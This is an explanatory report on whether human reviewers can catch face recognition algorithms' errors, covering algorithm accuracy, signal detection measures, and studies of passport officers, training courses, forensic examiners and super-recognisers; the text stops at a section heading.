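# Human review of AI decisions when the reviewers are poor at the task: evidence from face matching

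## What does human review of AI decisions assume?

A border officer who oversees automated passport gates checks decisions that a computer has already made. At each gate, a camera photographs the traveller, and a face recognition algorithm compares the photograph with the one in the passport. If the two are similar enough, the gate opens. The officer can look at the same two pictures and stop a traveller the gate let through, or admit one it refused. A reviewer is a person who, like this officer, checks an AI decision and can accept or overturn it.

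Many AI safeguards rest on the idea that a machine will sometimes make mistakes and that a person who reviews its output will notice them. That idea contains three separate assumptions.

Human review assumes that the reviewer can tell right answers from wrong ones. An officer who cannot tell two similar men apart will not stop an impostor, however long she looks. Review also assumes that the AI's answer does not sway her. She usually knows that the gate has opened before she compares the pictures, and that knowledge may affect how she judges them. Finally, it assumes that her errors differ from the AI's. If she and the algorithm confuse the same look-alikes, she will approve the false matches she is there to stop, even if she judges most other travellers correctly.

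Any of these assumptions can fail while the others hold. For example, a reviewer who is good at matching faces may still defer to the machine, and identical twins may fool a reviewer who ignores the machine. The Federation of American Scientists' 2026 policy report, *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*, warns that a "human in the loop" is not enough to make face recognition safe, because the algorithms are often more accurate than people, their errors fall on difficult cases, and people may be unable to correct those errors.

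There are other reasons to keep a person at the gate. Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, point out that people can decide when automated matching is inappropriate and can take over when the equipment fails. An officer may also notice suspicious behaviour. None of this requires skill at comparing faces. Evidence that people compare faces badly therefore bears on how many of the algorithm's mistakes the officer will catch, but it is no argument for leaving the gates unstaffed.

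### Familiar and unfamiliar faces

Most people think they are good at recognising faces, and they are good with faces they know. They can recognise a friend in poor light, from the side or in a photograph taken twenty years ago. But the officer at the gate has to decide whether two images of strangers, or an image and a live stranger, show the same person. Psychologists call this task unfamiliar face matching. Howard and colleagues put error rates on it above 10%, and trained staff also make many errors.

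People's everyday success at recognising familiar faces helps to explain why organisations expect untrained reviewers to check face matches, when they would not expect the same for fingerprints. Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026), in *Detection of false positives by human reviewers*, note that employers often assign people to check face recognition results without any standard training in comparing faces. They attribute this to how often people recognise one another by face.

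### How an algorithm reaches a match

*Facial Recognition Technology* (2024), a report from the US National Academies, a scientific advisory body, divides a face recognition algorithm into three parts. A detector finds the face in a picture, then crops and resizes it. A feature extractor, today a neural network, converts the cropped face into a list of numbers called a template. A comparator takes two templates and returns a similarity score, which is higher the more alike the faces are. Developers train the network on large collections of labelled photographs so that two pictures of the same person get a high score despite changes in lighting, expression or age, and pictures of different people get a low one.

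The owner of the system then chooses a threshold, the score above which the algorithm declares a match. A score is not a probability. Some developers use a scale from 0 to 1, others 0 to 100, and at least one uses 0 to 19,000, so a score of 0.93 does not mean a 93% chance that the faces belong to one person. The National Academies caution that operators sometimes treat a score as "strong" anyway, which can bias the person who reviews the images. A low score may come from images of two different people or from a badly focused image of one person.

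The algorithm can make two kinds of error. In a false match, it matches pictures of two different people. In a false non-match, it fails to match two pictures of the same person. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which runs the main public tests of these algorithms, gives the standard measures in *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025). The false match rate is the share of different-person comparisons that score at or above the threshold. The false non-match rate is the share of same-person comparisons that score below it. Raising the threshold lowers the false match rate but raises the false non-match rate, and no setting removes both errors. Owners usually choose a threshold to meet a security target, though some choose one to limit how many cases go to human reviewers.

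A false match rate of one in a million means that the system wrongly accepts one in a million comparisons between different people. The share of admitted travellers who are impostors may be different, because it also depends on how many impostors try the gate.

The passport gate performs one-to-one verification, which means it compares a live photograph with one stored photograph and reports whether they match. In a one-to-many search, the algorithm compares a photograph with every entry in a database to find out who the person is. Searching is harder because the algorithm has to give a low score to every wrong entry. At a threshold that produces one false match per million comparisons, a search of 12 million photographs for someone who is not among them would produce about twelve false matches on average. Searches of large databases therefore need stricter thresholds.

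Police investigators usually search without a threshold. The algorithm returns a candidate list of the most similar faces in the database for a person to check. It does so even when the wanted person is not in the database, in which case every face on the list is wrong. The National Academies therefore put the algorithm's false positive rate in searches without a threshold at 100%. The reviewer is then the only protection against a false match, and some of these searches have ended in wrongful arrests.

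### How accurate the algorithms are now

Current algorithms make very few errors on good photographs. Edakoth and colleagues summarise their accuracy as false non-match rates below 1% at false match rates below 0.0001%, or one in a million. The latest NIST results support this. *FRTE 1:1 Verification* summarises those results as of 19 October 2026. It was published by Neurotechnology, a company whose own algorithm is in the test. The table shows the share of same-person pairs that the best algorithm and the median developer's algorithm missed.

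| Images compared | False match rate | Best | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visa photo and border photo | 0.0001% | 0.14% | 0.78% |
| The same, with heads turned 45° or more relative to each other | 0.0001% | 0.24% | 3.85% |
| Two border photos | 0.0001% | 0.28% | 4.70% |
| Two police mugshots | 0.001% | 0.20% | 0.44% |
| Two mugshots taken 12 or more years apart | 0.001% | 0.19% | 0.61% |
| Border photo and unattended kiosk photo | 0.001% | 3.34% | 13.17% |

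In the comparison of visa and border photographs, which most resembles the check at a passport gate, the best algorithm missed about one genuine pair in 700. This rate should not be compared directly with the human error rate of over 10%, because researchers often choose difficult pairs for tests on people. Still, Howard and colleagues reported in 2020 that modern algorithms outperformed people at matching unfamiliar faces, and the algorithms have improved since.

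Picture quality makes the largest difference in the table. The kiosk photographs came from cooperative travellers, but no operator was present, and many show the face tilted or partly out of the frame. Even the best algorithm missed one pair in 30, at a looser threshold than in the visa test. Surveillance footage is worse still. The National Academies describe a search for one heavily blurred face among 12 million mugshots. One algorithm ranked the right person 16th and another ranked him 42nd, while the others in the test did not find him. An investigator using the better of those two lists would have had to rule out 15 strangers, whom the algorithm had scored as more similar, before reaching the right man.

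Accuracy also depends on the developer. Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm*, a trade press report on an earlier 2026 round, covers more than 350 algorithms. The algorithm ranked 112th on border photographs missed 1.08% of genuine pairs, about four times the share the best algorithm missed in October.

False matches happen mainly because people really do look alike. When NIST placed a woman's photograph among 12 million others and searched with a picture of her sister, every algorithm returned the first woman's photograph as the closest match. A stricter threshold can separate sisters, but current algorithms cannot tell identical twins apart, and twins of this kind make up about 0.4% of US births. False match rates also vary between populations. The Federation of American Scientists found that, among the ten best systems in NIST's tests,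 the rate was on average about 23 times as high for West Africans as for Eastern Europeans. A gate applies one threshold to everyone, so the false match rate its owner chose may be far from the rate for a particular traveller.

Twins are also the clearest reason to hope that a person will catch what an algorithm misses. Most algorithms shrink each face to a small square, sometimes only 112 pixels wide, in which moles and scars disappear. A reviewer can see these marks if the photographs are sharp and there is enough time to study them, and a mole on only one of the faces may show that the photographs are of different twins.

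### How to measure a reviewer

The obvious measure of a reviewer, the percentage of pairs she judges correctly, depends on both how well she distinguishes same-person pairs from different-person pairs and how readily she answers "same" when she is unsure. Signal detection theory, a standard tool in the psychology of perception, separates the two.

In this theory, a reviewer works much like a face recognition algorithm. She forms an impression of how similar two faces are, which corresponds to the algorithm's score. She answers "same" when that impression is stronger than some internal cut-off, which corresponds to the threshold. Same-person pairs tend to give stronger impressions of similarity than different-person pairs, but she makes errors because the two ranges overlap.

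Sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", measures how far apart the two ranges lie, and so how well she tells same-person pairs from different-person pairs, regardless of any leaning towards one answer. The criterion, c, measures that leaning. Both come from two observed rates: H, the share of same-person pairs to which she answers "same", and F, the share of different-person pairs to which she answers "same". The function z converts each share into a position on the standard bell curve, so that z(0.5) is 0, shares above 0.5 give positive values and shares below 0.5 give negative ones.

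d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

Suppose one officer answers "same" to 80% of same-person pairs and 20% of different-person pairs. Since z(0.80) is 0.84 and z(0.20) is −0.84, her d′ is 1.68 and her c is 0, which means she leans towards neither answer. A second officer answers "same" to 90% of same-person pairs and 35% of different-person pairs. The z values are 1.28 and −0.39, which give a d′ of 1.67 and a c of −0.45. The two officers distinguish same-person pairs from different-person pairs almost equally well, but the negative c shows that the second leans towards "same".

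The officer with no leaning would stop 80 out of 100 impostors, while her colleague, who leans towards accepting travellers, would stop only 65. Out of 100 honest travellers, she would wrongly stop 20 and her colleague 10. If one traveller in 100 is an impostor, she is right 80% of the time and her colleague almost 90%, so the colleague would score higher on percentage correct despite letting more impostors through.

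The separation also helps test whether an AI's answer sways people. If a label reading "same person" distracts a reviewer from the faces, her d′ should fall. If she examines them just as closely but becomes more willing to agree with the label, her d′ should stay the same while c changes. Howard and colleagues designed their experiment to distinguish these two effects.

Researchers often ask for a degree of certainty instead of a plain yes or no. Howard and colleagues used a seven-point scale running from "absolutely certain" that the faces belong to different people, through "not sure", to "absolutely certain" that they belong to the same person. An analyst can place the cut-off between "same" and "different" at any of the six gaps in the scale and calculate H and F for each. Plotting H against F gives a curve, and the area under the curve (AUC) measures accuracy across all cut-offs. An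 AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect. AUC equals the probability that a randomly chosen same-person pair will get a higher rating than a randomly chosen different-person pair. If the two ranges of impressions are bell curves of equal width, AUC can be calculated from d′, and both officers in the example score about 0.88. Algorithms also produce graded scores, so researchers can use AUC to compare them with people.

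These numbers all depend on the pairs in the test, not just on the person taking it. An officer with a d′ of 1.68 on a general set of photographs may do much worse on impostors whom an algorithm has already wrongly matched, and those are the ones she has to catch at the gate.

### Two ways to combine a person and an algorithm

The passport gate is an example of sequential review, in which the reviewer sees the AI's decision and then makes the final one. All three assumptions matter here because the reviewer can overturn the AI's correct decisions as well as its wrong ones.

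In the alternative, independent fusion, the person and the AI judge separately and a fixed rule combines their judgements. An officer might rate a pair on the seven-point scale without knowing the algorithm's score, after which a computer converts both to a common scale and averages them. The AI cannot sway her because she has not seen its answer. The rule also controls how much her opinion counts, whereas in sequential review she can overturn the algorithm on a hunch. But fusion gains nothing from a person who makes the same errors as the algorithm, and it takes more of her time, because she has to judge each pair before anyone knows whether it is difficult for the algorithm. Edakoth and colleagues, who call the two designs "sequential" and "pooled", observe that government identity checks normally follow the sequential one.

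### Why test the assumptions on faces?

Face matching, unlike most work with AI, has what the Federation of American Scientists called "an objectively correct solution". Apart from the occasional mislabelled picture, researchers know whether two photographs show the same person, so they can collect pairs on which an algorithm has failed, show them to hundreds of people and count how many notice the error. With a medical forecast or a hiring recommendation, the right answer may not be known for years or may stay in dispute. Psychologists have also spent decades measuring how well people match faces, and NIST's tests provide a comparable record for algorithms.

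Every conclusion drawn from this example is limited because the algorithm doesn't give reasons that an officer could check. It supplies a score or a verdict, and the template behind it is a list of numbers that no officer could read. A reviewer can run a computer program or look up the cases cited in a legal memo, but the officer at the gate has only the two faces and her own impression of them.

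## How accurate are trained staff at matching unfamiliar faces?

In the 1990s, when banks were considering printing customers' photographs on credit cards, psychologists began to measure how reliable such impressions are. Kemp, Towell and Pike (1997), in *When Seeing Should Not Be Believing*, tested the idea in a supermarket after closing time with six experienced cashiers.

*Biometrics*, a chapter of Ross Anderson's textbook on computer security, describes the set-up. Each of 44 students had four cards. One showed a recent photograph of the student, and another showed an older photograph of the student with different hair or clothes. The third showed a stranger, the best look-alike the researchers could find among about a hundred pictures. The fourth showed a randomly chosen stranger of the same sex and race. The students went through the checkout several times with different cards. The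 cashiers knew the purpose of the experiment and that some of the cards would be false.

The cashiers judged about two-thirds of the cards correctly. *Who is the Usual Suspect?* (Taubert, van Golde and Verstraten, 2017) reports that they turned away only 36% of the cards that showed a look-alike and were wrong on more than 30% of the cards whose photograph did not resemble the student. They accepted half of the fraudulent cards and refused many valid ones, according to a news summary in Times Higher Education.

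At least two banks that tried photo cards nevertheless saw a substantial drop in fraud. Anderson's textbook attributes this to deterrence. A thief may avoid using a card with someone else's face on it because he doesn't know how seldom cashiers would notice. A fall in fraud after an organisation introduces human checks is therefore weak evidence that the checkers can spot fraud.

The small pictures on the cards may have made the cashiers' task harder, but people also make many errors with good photographs. In *Verification of face identities from images captured on video* (1999), Bruce, Henderson and colleagues showed people a target face above ten high-resolution photographs of young men and asked them to pick out the target or say he was absent. All the faces looked straight at the camera in similar light, and the two pictures of the target were taken minutes apart. Participants still got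 about 30% of the arrays wrong. Taubert and colleagues point out that same-day pictures make the task easier, since the target's hair has not changed, and that accuracy falls further when months separate the photographs.

People still make many errors when the person they are matching is in front of them. White, Burton and colleagues (2014), in *Redesigning photo-ID to improve unfamiliar face matching performance*, cite an experiment by Megreya and Burton in which people compared a live person with a recent, high-quality photograph. With no time limit, they made errors more than 15% of the time. In another experiment, by Davis and Valentine, people compared a live person with a good video clip only a week old. They failed to match 26% of the people who were in the clip and wrongly matched more than 40% of those who were not.

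### Passport officers

Passport officers provide a stronger test of human review, because comparing faces is part of their job. In *Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching*, White, Kemp and colleagues (2014) tested 49 officers at the Sydney Passport Office during normal working hours. The officers decide who is eligible for an Australian passport, which involves checking applicants against their photo ID, comparing old and new photographs at renewal, and looking for people applying twice. They had done the job for an average of eight years and seven months, and all but three had taken a short course in comparing faces feature by feature. The researchers expected them to do better than students.

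In the first test, 30 officers sat at their desks while 34 students played applicants. Each student handed over a card with a code number. The officer typed the number into a laptop, which displayed a photograph for ten seconds, and decided whether it showed the student. About half of the photographs were of someone else. The students could not see the screen and did not know which photographs were false, so they had no reason to look nervous when the photograph was not of them.

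The officers wrongly rejected 6% of the valid photographs and accepted 14% of the fraudulent ones. Those rates correspond to a d′ of about 2.6, well above the 1.68 of the imaginary officer in the earlier example. The corresponding c is about −0.24, a slight bias towards answering "same". Length of service did not predict accuracy.

Missing one impostor in seven is a poor result for a security check, and real impostors would be harder to catch. The photographs in the test were only a few days old, whereas a passport photograph may be ten years old. The researchers also had to choose each look-alike from a varied group of 17 students of the same sex, while a criminal has a wider choice. *Use-inspired basic research on individual differences in face identification* explains that because modern passports are difficult to alter, a person who wants to cross a border illegally may instead travel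 on a genuine passport that belongs to someone who looks similar. The impostor can also change hairstyle to match the picture. Finally, officers in the test saw a false photograph half the time, which gave them a good reason to be suspicious that they would not have on an ordinary day.

Two years later, White and colleagues tested how well officers compare one photograph with another, a skill passport offices rely on when they process renewals. If a passport holder sends in a look-alike's picture with a renewal application and nobody notices, the office will issue a real passport that the look-alike can use. Twenty-one of the original students each supplied a new photograph and a copy of the one on their current driving licence or passport. Twenty-seven officers and 38 untrained students then judged 84 pairs at their own pace. Each pair contained a new photograph and either an official one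 or one from the first experiment.

Across both officers and students, participants correctly matched only 70.9% of same-person pairs but correctly rejected 89.4% of different-person pairs. These figures give a d′ of about 1.8 and a c of about 0.35, so people who compared older photographs leaned towards answering "different". The researchers suggest this is because people look less like their old photographs as the years pass, but don't come to look more like a stranger's. A reviewer with this leaning would catch more impostors but would also challenge almost three in ten honest applicants.

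The officers were not significantly more accurate than the students overall. They were more accurate on same-person pairs that included an official photograph, where the students did especially badly. The officers also took much longer to decide.

Thirty officers also took the Glasgow Face Matching Test, a standard test with published scores for the general population. Half of its 40 pairs of photographs show the same person, photographed a few minutes apart with different cameras. The officers averaged 79.2%, against 81.3% for the 194 people whose scores set the norm. The comparison may be a little unfair to the officers, because they saw each pair for six seconds on a projector screen, while people usually take the test without a time limit. Even so, it gives no sign that eight years in the job had made them more accurate than the public.

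Accuracy varies widely between individuals. Some officers made no errors on a test, while others scored below 70% on tasks where guessing would give 50%. Luck explains part of this variation. On a 40-pair test, the scores of equally able people would have a standard deviation of about 6 percentage points by chance alone. The officers' standard deviation on the Glasgow test was 10.4 points, so most of the variation in their scores probably reflects real differences in ability. Officers who did well on the Glasgow test also tended to catch more false photographs in the live test, but their Glasgow scores did not predict how many valid photographs they accepted.

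### Checking an algorithm's candidate list

A researcher chose the non-matching faces in the Sydney tests, but an algorithm chooses them when staff review the results of a face recognition search. White, Dunn and colleagues (2015) published the first test of how well people review candidate lists from a working system, in *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*. The Australian Passport Office runs such searches to check whether an applicant already holds a passport under another name.

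The researchers used real application photographs from people who had agreed to take part in research. For each applicant, commercial software searched more than a million passport photographs and returned the eight most similar faces. In half of the lists, the researchers replaced the lowest-ranked face with a photograph from the applicant's own previous application. Participants had to find the applicant among the eight faces or answer that the applicant was absent.

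The first experiment tested 36 students, who judged 300 lists each with no time limit. They were right on 45.1% of the lists for adults aged 40 to 47, 41.1% for applicants aged 14 to 22, and 39.0% for children aged 6 to 13. Children's faces change much faster than adults' faces, so the students did worst on them even though the children's two photographs were about six years apart on average, compared with almost ten years for the adults.

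The second experiment compared 24 review staff, seven facial examiners, and 48 students and members of the public. The review staff were passport officers with limited training who checked about 60 candidate lists a day among their other duties. The facial examiners were specialists with more training who analysed photographs in suspected fraud cases. Everyone judged 180 lists, with 18 seconds for each.

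The review staff were right on 48.1% of the lists, and the untrained people, who had never tried the task, were right on 47.6%. The staff did this task dozens of times a day and were using the same software they used at work. Because the applicant was missing from half of the lists, a person who answered "not there" every time would have scored 50%. That person would never have caught a fraud, though, and the review staff did find some of the applicants.

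The seven examiners were right on 69.1% of the lists. Because the group was small and its scores varied widely, the true average for examiners could plausibly be anywhere from about 54% to 85%. Their advantage came from picking the wrong face less often. When the applicant was on the list, they wrongly answered "not there" as often as everybody else. In a police search, their caution could help prevent the arrest of innocent people, but it would not help them notice a culprit whom other reviewers had missed. It is unclear from the study whether the examiners' advantage came from natural ability, training or feedback from colleagues.

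These results were much worse than the 30% error rate that Bruce and colleagues found with ten faces. One reason is that the photographs were taken years apart instead of minutes, which made it harder to recognise an applicant who was on the list. White and colleagues attribute the errors on lists without the applicant, which ageing does not explain, to the software. It can find closer look-alikes among a million strangers than a researcher can in a small collection.

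The researchers also estimated how human error affects the accuracy of the whole system. In a NIST test on 1.6 million mugshots, the software had placed the right person among its top eight candidates in about 90% of searches. Since reviewers judged about half of the lists wrongly, the researchers proposed halving the software's test score to estimate accuracy in use. This calculation is crude because the test covers only searches for people who are in the database, while the reviewers' score also includes lists from which the applicant was missing. The underlying point is still sound, because a search achieves nothing if the software returns the right face and the reviewer passes over it.

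Fraud is also much rarer in real passport checks than it was in the experiment, where applicants appeared on half of the lists so that the researchers could measure accuracy in a short session. By one estimate, about one passport application in 400 is fraudulent. Laboratory studies have found that people miss more false identities when these are rare, so White and colleagues warn that reviewers may do substantially worse at work than in the test.

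### Other professionals

Later studies have mostly found the same weak link between experience and accuracy, but some groups of professionals have done better than the Sydney officers. Wirth and Carbon (2017) found that German federal police officers at Munich Airport were better than novices at a passport-checking task, although the officers still missed many frauds. This contradicts the idea that ordinary professionals have no advantage, but it conflicts less with the Australian figures, because small samples can make a modest difference hard to detect. The candidate-list results came from 24 review staff and 48 untrained people, and are compatible with a true advantage for the staff of up to about seven percentage points.

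As in Sydney, the German officers with longer service were no more accurate than their colleagues. Papesh (2018) also found that years of checking identity documents did not make people better at it.

Wirth and Carbon also tested the effect of time pressure. Some participants had no time limit, others had just under six seconds per face, and a third group had 25 minutes for the whole set. Sensitivity was lowest in this last group, which had to budget its own time. Time pressure did not affect how well people accepted genuine holders, but it made them miss more impostors. Border officers with a queue in front of them work under a similar limit.

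The 2015 study included only a small number of examiners, but two other studies, one also led by White, found that forensic examiners outperformed untrained people when comparing pairs of faces. Phillips and colleagues (2018) later found the same. Forensic examiners are a small minority of the people who review face matches.

### Why staff do not notice their errors

Reviewers who are wrong this often do not realise it, partly because their everyday success with familiar faces leads them to overestimate their skill with strangers.

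An experiment from 2011 shows how much harder it is to match strangers' faces than familiar ones. Scientific American's *How hard is it to catch a fake passport* describes how researchers gave people 40 photographs of two Dutch celebrities and asked them to make one pile for each person pictured. Almost all the Dutch participants made two piles. British participants, who did not know the celebrities, made an average of 7.5 because they mistook different photographs of the same person for photographs of different people.

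Both groups had the same photographs, so picture quality cannot explain this. White, Burton and colleagues used a similar method with celebrities who were famous only in Britain or only in Australia, and tested people in both countries. Participants matched the faces more accurately when the celebrities were from their own country. One explanation is that each encounter with a face adds to a stored impression of it, until the viewer knows which features stay the same and which depend on the light or the camera. A reviewer with only two pictures of a stranger cannot tell whether a difference between them comes from the camera or the face.

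Knowing the person can make up for poor footage. Burton, Wilson and colleagues (1999), in *Face Recognition in Poor-Quality Video*, showed people security footage and then asked them to pick out the faces they had seen from a set of clear photographs. Viewers who knew the people in the footage were almost perfect, while those who did not were barely better than chance.

People seem unaware of how much their accuracy at matching faces depends on familiarity. Ritchie and colleagues (2015) found that viewers were right on about 85% of pairs of photos of celebrities they knew and 70% of pairs showing celebrities they did not know. The viewers also expected other people to do better on the faces that they themselves knew. People also tend to assume that passport officers are better at the task than the public.

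The work does little to correct these beliefs. White, Kemp and colleagues note that passport officers rarely find out whether their decisions were right. An officer who refuses an honest applicant may learn of the mistake, because the applicant will probably complain and produce more documents. She is less likely to learn that she has accepted an impostor, which is the error the check exists to prevent, because the impostor has every reason to keep quiet.

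Accepted impostors are also too rare for an officer to notice a pattern. If one application in 400 is fraudulent and she misses 14% of impostors, as in the live test, she will accept one impostor for roughly every 2,900 applications she handles. She would be right 99.75% of the time if she approved everybody. An officer can therefore spend years making thousands of correct decisions and have hardly any evidence of how well she detects impostors.

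## Do experience, training or selection make reviewers better?

Reviewers get so little feedback that they have few chances to learn from experience. The Sydney passport officers with up to 21 years' service were no more accurate than their newer colleagues. *Do professional facial image comparison training courses work?* (Towler, Kemp and colleagues, 2019) cites four studies of whether length of service is related to accuracy at matching faces, and none found a relationship.

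These studies compared colleagues with different lengths of service instead of following the same people over time, so they could miss some learning if the best staff tend to move to other jobs. They also covered only staff who make many fast decisions. *Selecting police super-recognisers* (Dunn, Towler and colleagues, 2023) points out that fingerprint experts do improve with training and experience. Relying on experience costs an employer nothing extra, but there is no sign so far that long service makes ordinary face reviewers more accurate.

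### Professional training courses

The usual way to reduce errors is to send staff on a course. Many agencies treat attendance as proof of competence, and courts accept training as evidence of expertise. Towler and colleagues examined the teaching materials of eleven courses, nine from government agencies in Australia, Finland, the UK and the US and two from a biometrics company. Most courses lasted one day. All taught facial anatomy and how to compare faces one feature at a time. Fewer than half mentioned that matching unfamiliar faces is difficult, and only two referred to research on error rates.

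The researchers then evaluated four of the courses. Trainees matched faces before and after their course. A control group took the same tests before and after training that the researchers expected to have no effect on face matching, such as a workplace safety course.

Two of the courses were online and lasted an hour. Sixty students took one or the other, and neither course improved their scores on any of three tests. The third course was a half-day class for 204 staff at an Australian government agency, who had compared faces at work for an average of seven years. It didn't improve their scores either, even among those who had never taken such a course. Depending on the test, the results were 5 to 14 times more likely if the half-day course did nothing than if it worked. This is evidence that the course didn't work, which a non-significant result alone would not have been.

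The fourth course lasted three days and introduced 32 British police officers and civilian staff to the methods of forensic specialists. The trainees improved on a version of the Glasgow test, reaching 93%, and on a test with photographs of male models. They did not improve on the test closest to their real job, which used pairs of pictures from police casework. Each pair had one good photograph and one picture of poor quality, often a frame from a security camera. After the course, the trainees judged 72% of these pairs correctly, compared with 71% for untrained students.

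The trainees took the final tests the day after the course ended, so it is unknown whether even the gain on the Glasgow test lasted. An agency would lose 300 working days by sending 100 people on the course.

### Learning which features to compare

The courses may fail because they tell people to compare features without saying which ones matter. Towler, Keshwa and colleagues tried to fix this in *Diagnostic Feature Training Improves Face Matching Accuracy* (2021). In earlier research, members of the team had asked forensic specialists and novices to rate how similar eleven features looked in each pair of photographs. The researchers then calculated how well each feature's ratings predicted whether the photographs showed the same person. Among specialists, the most predictive ratings were those for the ears and for facial marks such as moles, freckles and scars. Novices thought these features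 were only moderately useful and paid more attention to the eyes and the shape of the face.

The team turned this finding into slides that took about six minutes to read. In the first experiment, 20 students learned to concentrate on ears and facial marks, and their average AUC rose from 0.83 to 0.88. Another 20 learned to rely on the mouth and face shape, and 20 more read about resolving conflicts. Neither of these groups improved.

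The second experiment, with 121 people online, gave a similar result. Those who learned about ears and facial marks went from 81% to 86% on the Glasgow test, while those who learned about the mouth and face shape fell from 81% to 74%. The first group improved at spotting different-person pairs, which is the skill a reviewer needs to catch false matches. This improvement reflected higher sensitivity, not a greater readiness to answer "different". When one picture in each pair was low quality, people still became better at spotting different-person pairs, but their overall accuracy did not rise significantly.

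The researchers estimated that six minutes of slides closed about half of the gap between novices and forensic specialists. Other researchers have had less success. Kramer (2023), in *Face matching and metacognition*, gave the slides on ears and marks to 113 people and the slides on conflict to 107. Both groups got slightly fewer pairs right afterwards. The conflict group's d′ fell from 1.23 to 1.03, while the ears-and-marks group's did not change significantly, so the training may have helped people maintain their performance through a long test. Carragher and colleagues (2022), in *Masked face identification is improved by diagnostic feature training*, used a version that took less than two minutes and did find a gain of about 5% when one of the faces wore a mask.

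The best features to compare may depend on the photographs. *Feature instructions improve face-matching accuracy* (Megreya and Bindemann, 2018) found some benefit from comparing eyebrows, whereas Megreya (2018) found that general instructions to compare faces feature by feature had no effect. The training is so cheap that even a small gain would be worth having. However, everyone in these experiments was tested within a few minutes of reading the slides, so an agency would have to test whether the effect lasts until the next shift.

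Feedback is another option, since reviewers get little of it at work. White, Kemp and Jenkins (2014), in *Feedback training for facial image comparison*, found that telling people whether each answer was right improved their accuracy on new faces, mainly among those who started out weak. Towler and colleagues (2021) nevertheless call the evidence mixed, citing five experiments that Alenezi and Bindemann (2013) report in *The effect of feedback on face matching accuracy*. Weaker performers also seem to learn from working in pairs, as they do better alone after judging faces with a better matcher. Both methods take more time than a set of slides, and feedback requires photographs for which the agency already knows the right answers.

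### Facial examiners and super-recognisers

Facial examiners are one of two groups of people who match faces much better than most. They compare images for criminal investigations and sometimes testify in court. They follow a written procedure, comparing faces one feature at a time, and may spend many hours on a case. Their training can last several years and includes supervision by senior colleagues. Examiners qualify through their training and job rather than a test score.

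Super-recognisers are people with an exceptional natural ability to recognise faces. Researchers and police forces find them by testing large numbers of people, but *When two fields collide* (Bate, Portch and Mestry, 2021) notes that the field does not define or identify super-recognisers consistently.

With only two seconds to look at each pair, super-recognisers did much better than students, but examiners did not. With 30 seconds, examiners also beat the students, and Dunn and colleagues found no significant difference between examiners and super-recognisers. Examiners' skill therefore depends on having time, which a busy border officer does not have.

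Phillips and colleagues (2018) compared both groups with other people and with algorithms on 20 pairs chosen to be difficult. The participants were 57 facial examiners, 30 less-trained professionals who make faster comparisons, 13 super-recognisers, 53 fingerprint examiners and 31 students. The four algorithms dated from 2015 to 2017.

Two later tests also used 20 difficult pairs. One was the 2018 proficiency test of the European Network of Forensic Science Institutes, which 16 examiners took as part of their professional assessment. Researchers then gave it to 37 super-recognisers, 106 novices and ten openly available neural networks. *A forensic facial examiner and professional team advantage for masked face identification* (Noyes, Moreton and colleagues, 2025) reports the other, in which 61 examiners, 84 members of the public and six algorithms matched an ordinary photograph with one of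 a person in a face mask. The table gives mean AUCs for the proficiency test and median AUCs for the other two tests.

| Test | Untrained people | Super-recognisers | Facial examiners | Algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phillips and colleagues, 2018 | 0.68 | 0.83 | 0.93 | 0.68 (2015) to 0.96 (best of 2017) |
| European proficiency test, 2018 | 0.76 | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.88 |
| Masked faces, 2025 | 0.65 | not tested | 0.88 | 0.98 |

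Examiners clearly outperformed untrained people in all three tests. Their lead over super-recognisers in the proficiency test was small and could be due to chance.

The algorithms improved quickly. In the test by Phillips and colleagues, the 2015 algorithm was only as accurate as the students, while the best 2017 algorithm was as accurate as the examiners. Algorithms have since improved further. In the test with masks, the three newest algorithms made no errors, although their developers had not designed them for masked faces. The three that did make errors dated from 2019 or earlier. This test was somewhat unfair to people, because Noyes and colleagues chose the pairs that volunteers had found hardest in a pilot study. Examiners might compare better on pairs that are hard for the algorithms.

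Accuracy also varies widely within groups. In the study by Phillips and colleagues, each group of face specialists included someone who made no errors and someone who scored below the typical student. Noyes and colleagues found that only 22 of their 61 examiners did clearly better than typical untrained people. Chance explains some of this spread, as it did among the passport officers. Even so, an agency cannot assume that a particular examiner is accurate just because examiners are accurate on average.

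### Different kinds of error

Examiners and super-recognisers reached similar accuracy in the proficiency test but made different mistakes. Examiners spent an average of 8.7 hours on the 20 pairs, and super-recognisers spent 1.1 hours. Everyone answered on an eleven-point scale from "different people" to "same person", with "inconclusive" in the middle. Super-recognisers chose "inconclusive" for 0.3% of answers. Examiners chose it for 9.1%, often on pairs that super-recognisers tended to get wrong.

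Almost a third of the super-recognisers' errors were highly confident "same person" answers about two different people. The examiners made no errors of this kind. Super-recognisers also leaned strongly towards answering "same", while examiners had no clear leaning. Super-recognisers are therefore a risky choice for checking an algorithm's matches, because they may approve false ones. They are better suited to searching for a face in a crowd, where missing the person may be the worse mistake and someone can check a wrong identification afterwards.

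The examiners' caution probably comes from their training. Phillips and colleagues had also found that examiners avoided the ends of the scale. Jeckeln, Mamassian and O'Toole (2022), in *Confidence judgments are associated with face identification accuracy*, report that the fingerprint examiners did the same, though they were less accurate at matching faces. They had similar forensic training. Police work alone does not seem to make people cautious, since police super-recognisers leaned more strongly towards "same" than super-recognisers from the general public.

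The neural networks differed from both groups of people. On same-person pairs, the networks' similarity scores tended to agree with people's judgments of which faces looked most alike, with an average correlation of 0.27. On different-person pairs the correlation was −0.19, so strangers who looked more alike to people tended to get lower similarity scores from the networks. This pattern would help human review, because a person could notice an algorithm's false matches. But the correlation is weak, and the test contained only seven different-person pairs.

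Newer research with a much larger group suggests otherwise. In *The influence of face recognition ability and race* (Dobolyi, Greenspan and colleagues, 2026), 4,000 people judged how similar faces were, and the researchers compared their answers with those of commercial and open-source algorithms. People and algorithms generally agreed. People with more natural ability agreed with the algorithms at least 15% more often, according to the University of Notre Dame's summary, *Is AI better at recognizing faces than you are?*. Ahmed Abbasi, one of the researchers, takes this as a sign that much of the population is not very good at recognising faces.

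The finding suggests that selecting able reviewers may have a drawback. They will make fewer errors, but their remaining errors may be more like the algorithm's. Agreement about similarity does not prove this, since two accurate judges will often agree simply because both are right. To find out, an agency would have to test its best reviewers on the algorithm's actual false matches.

### How many people could meet the bar?

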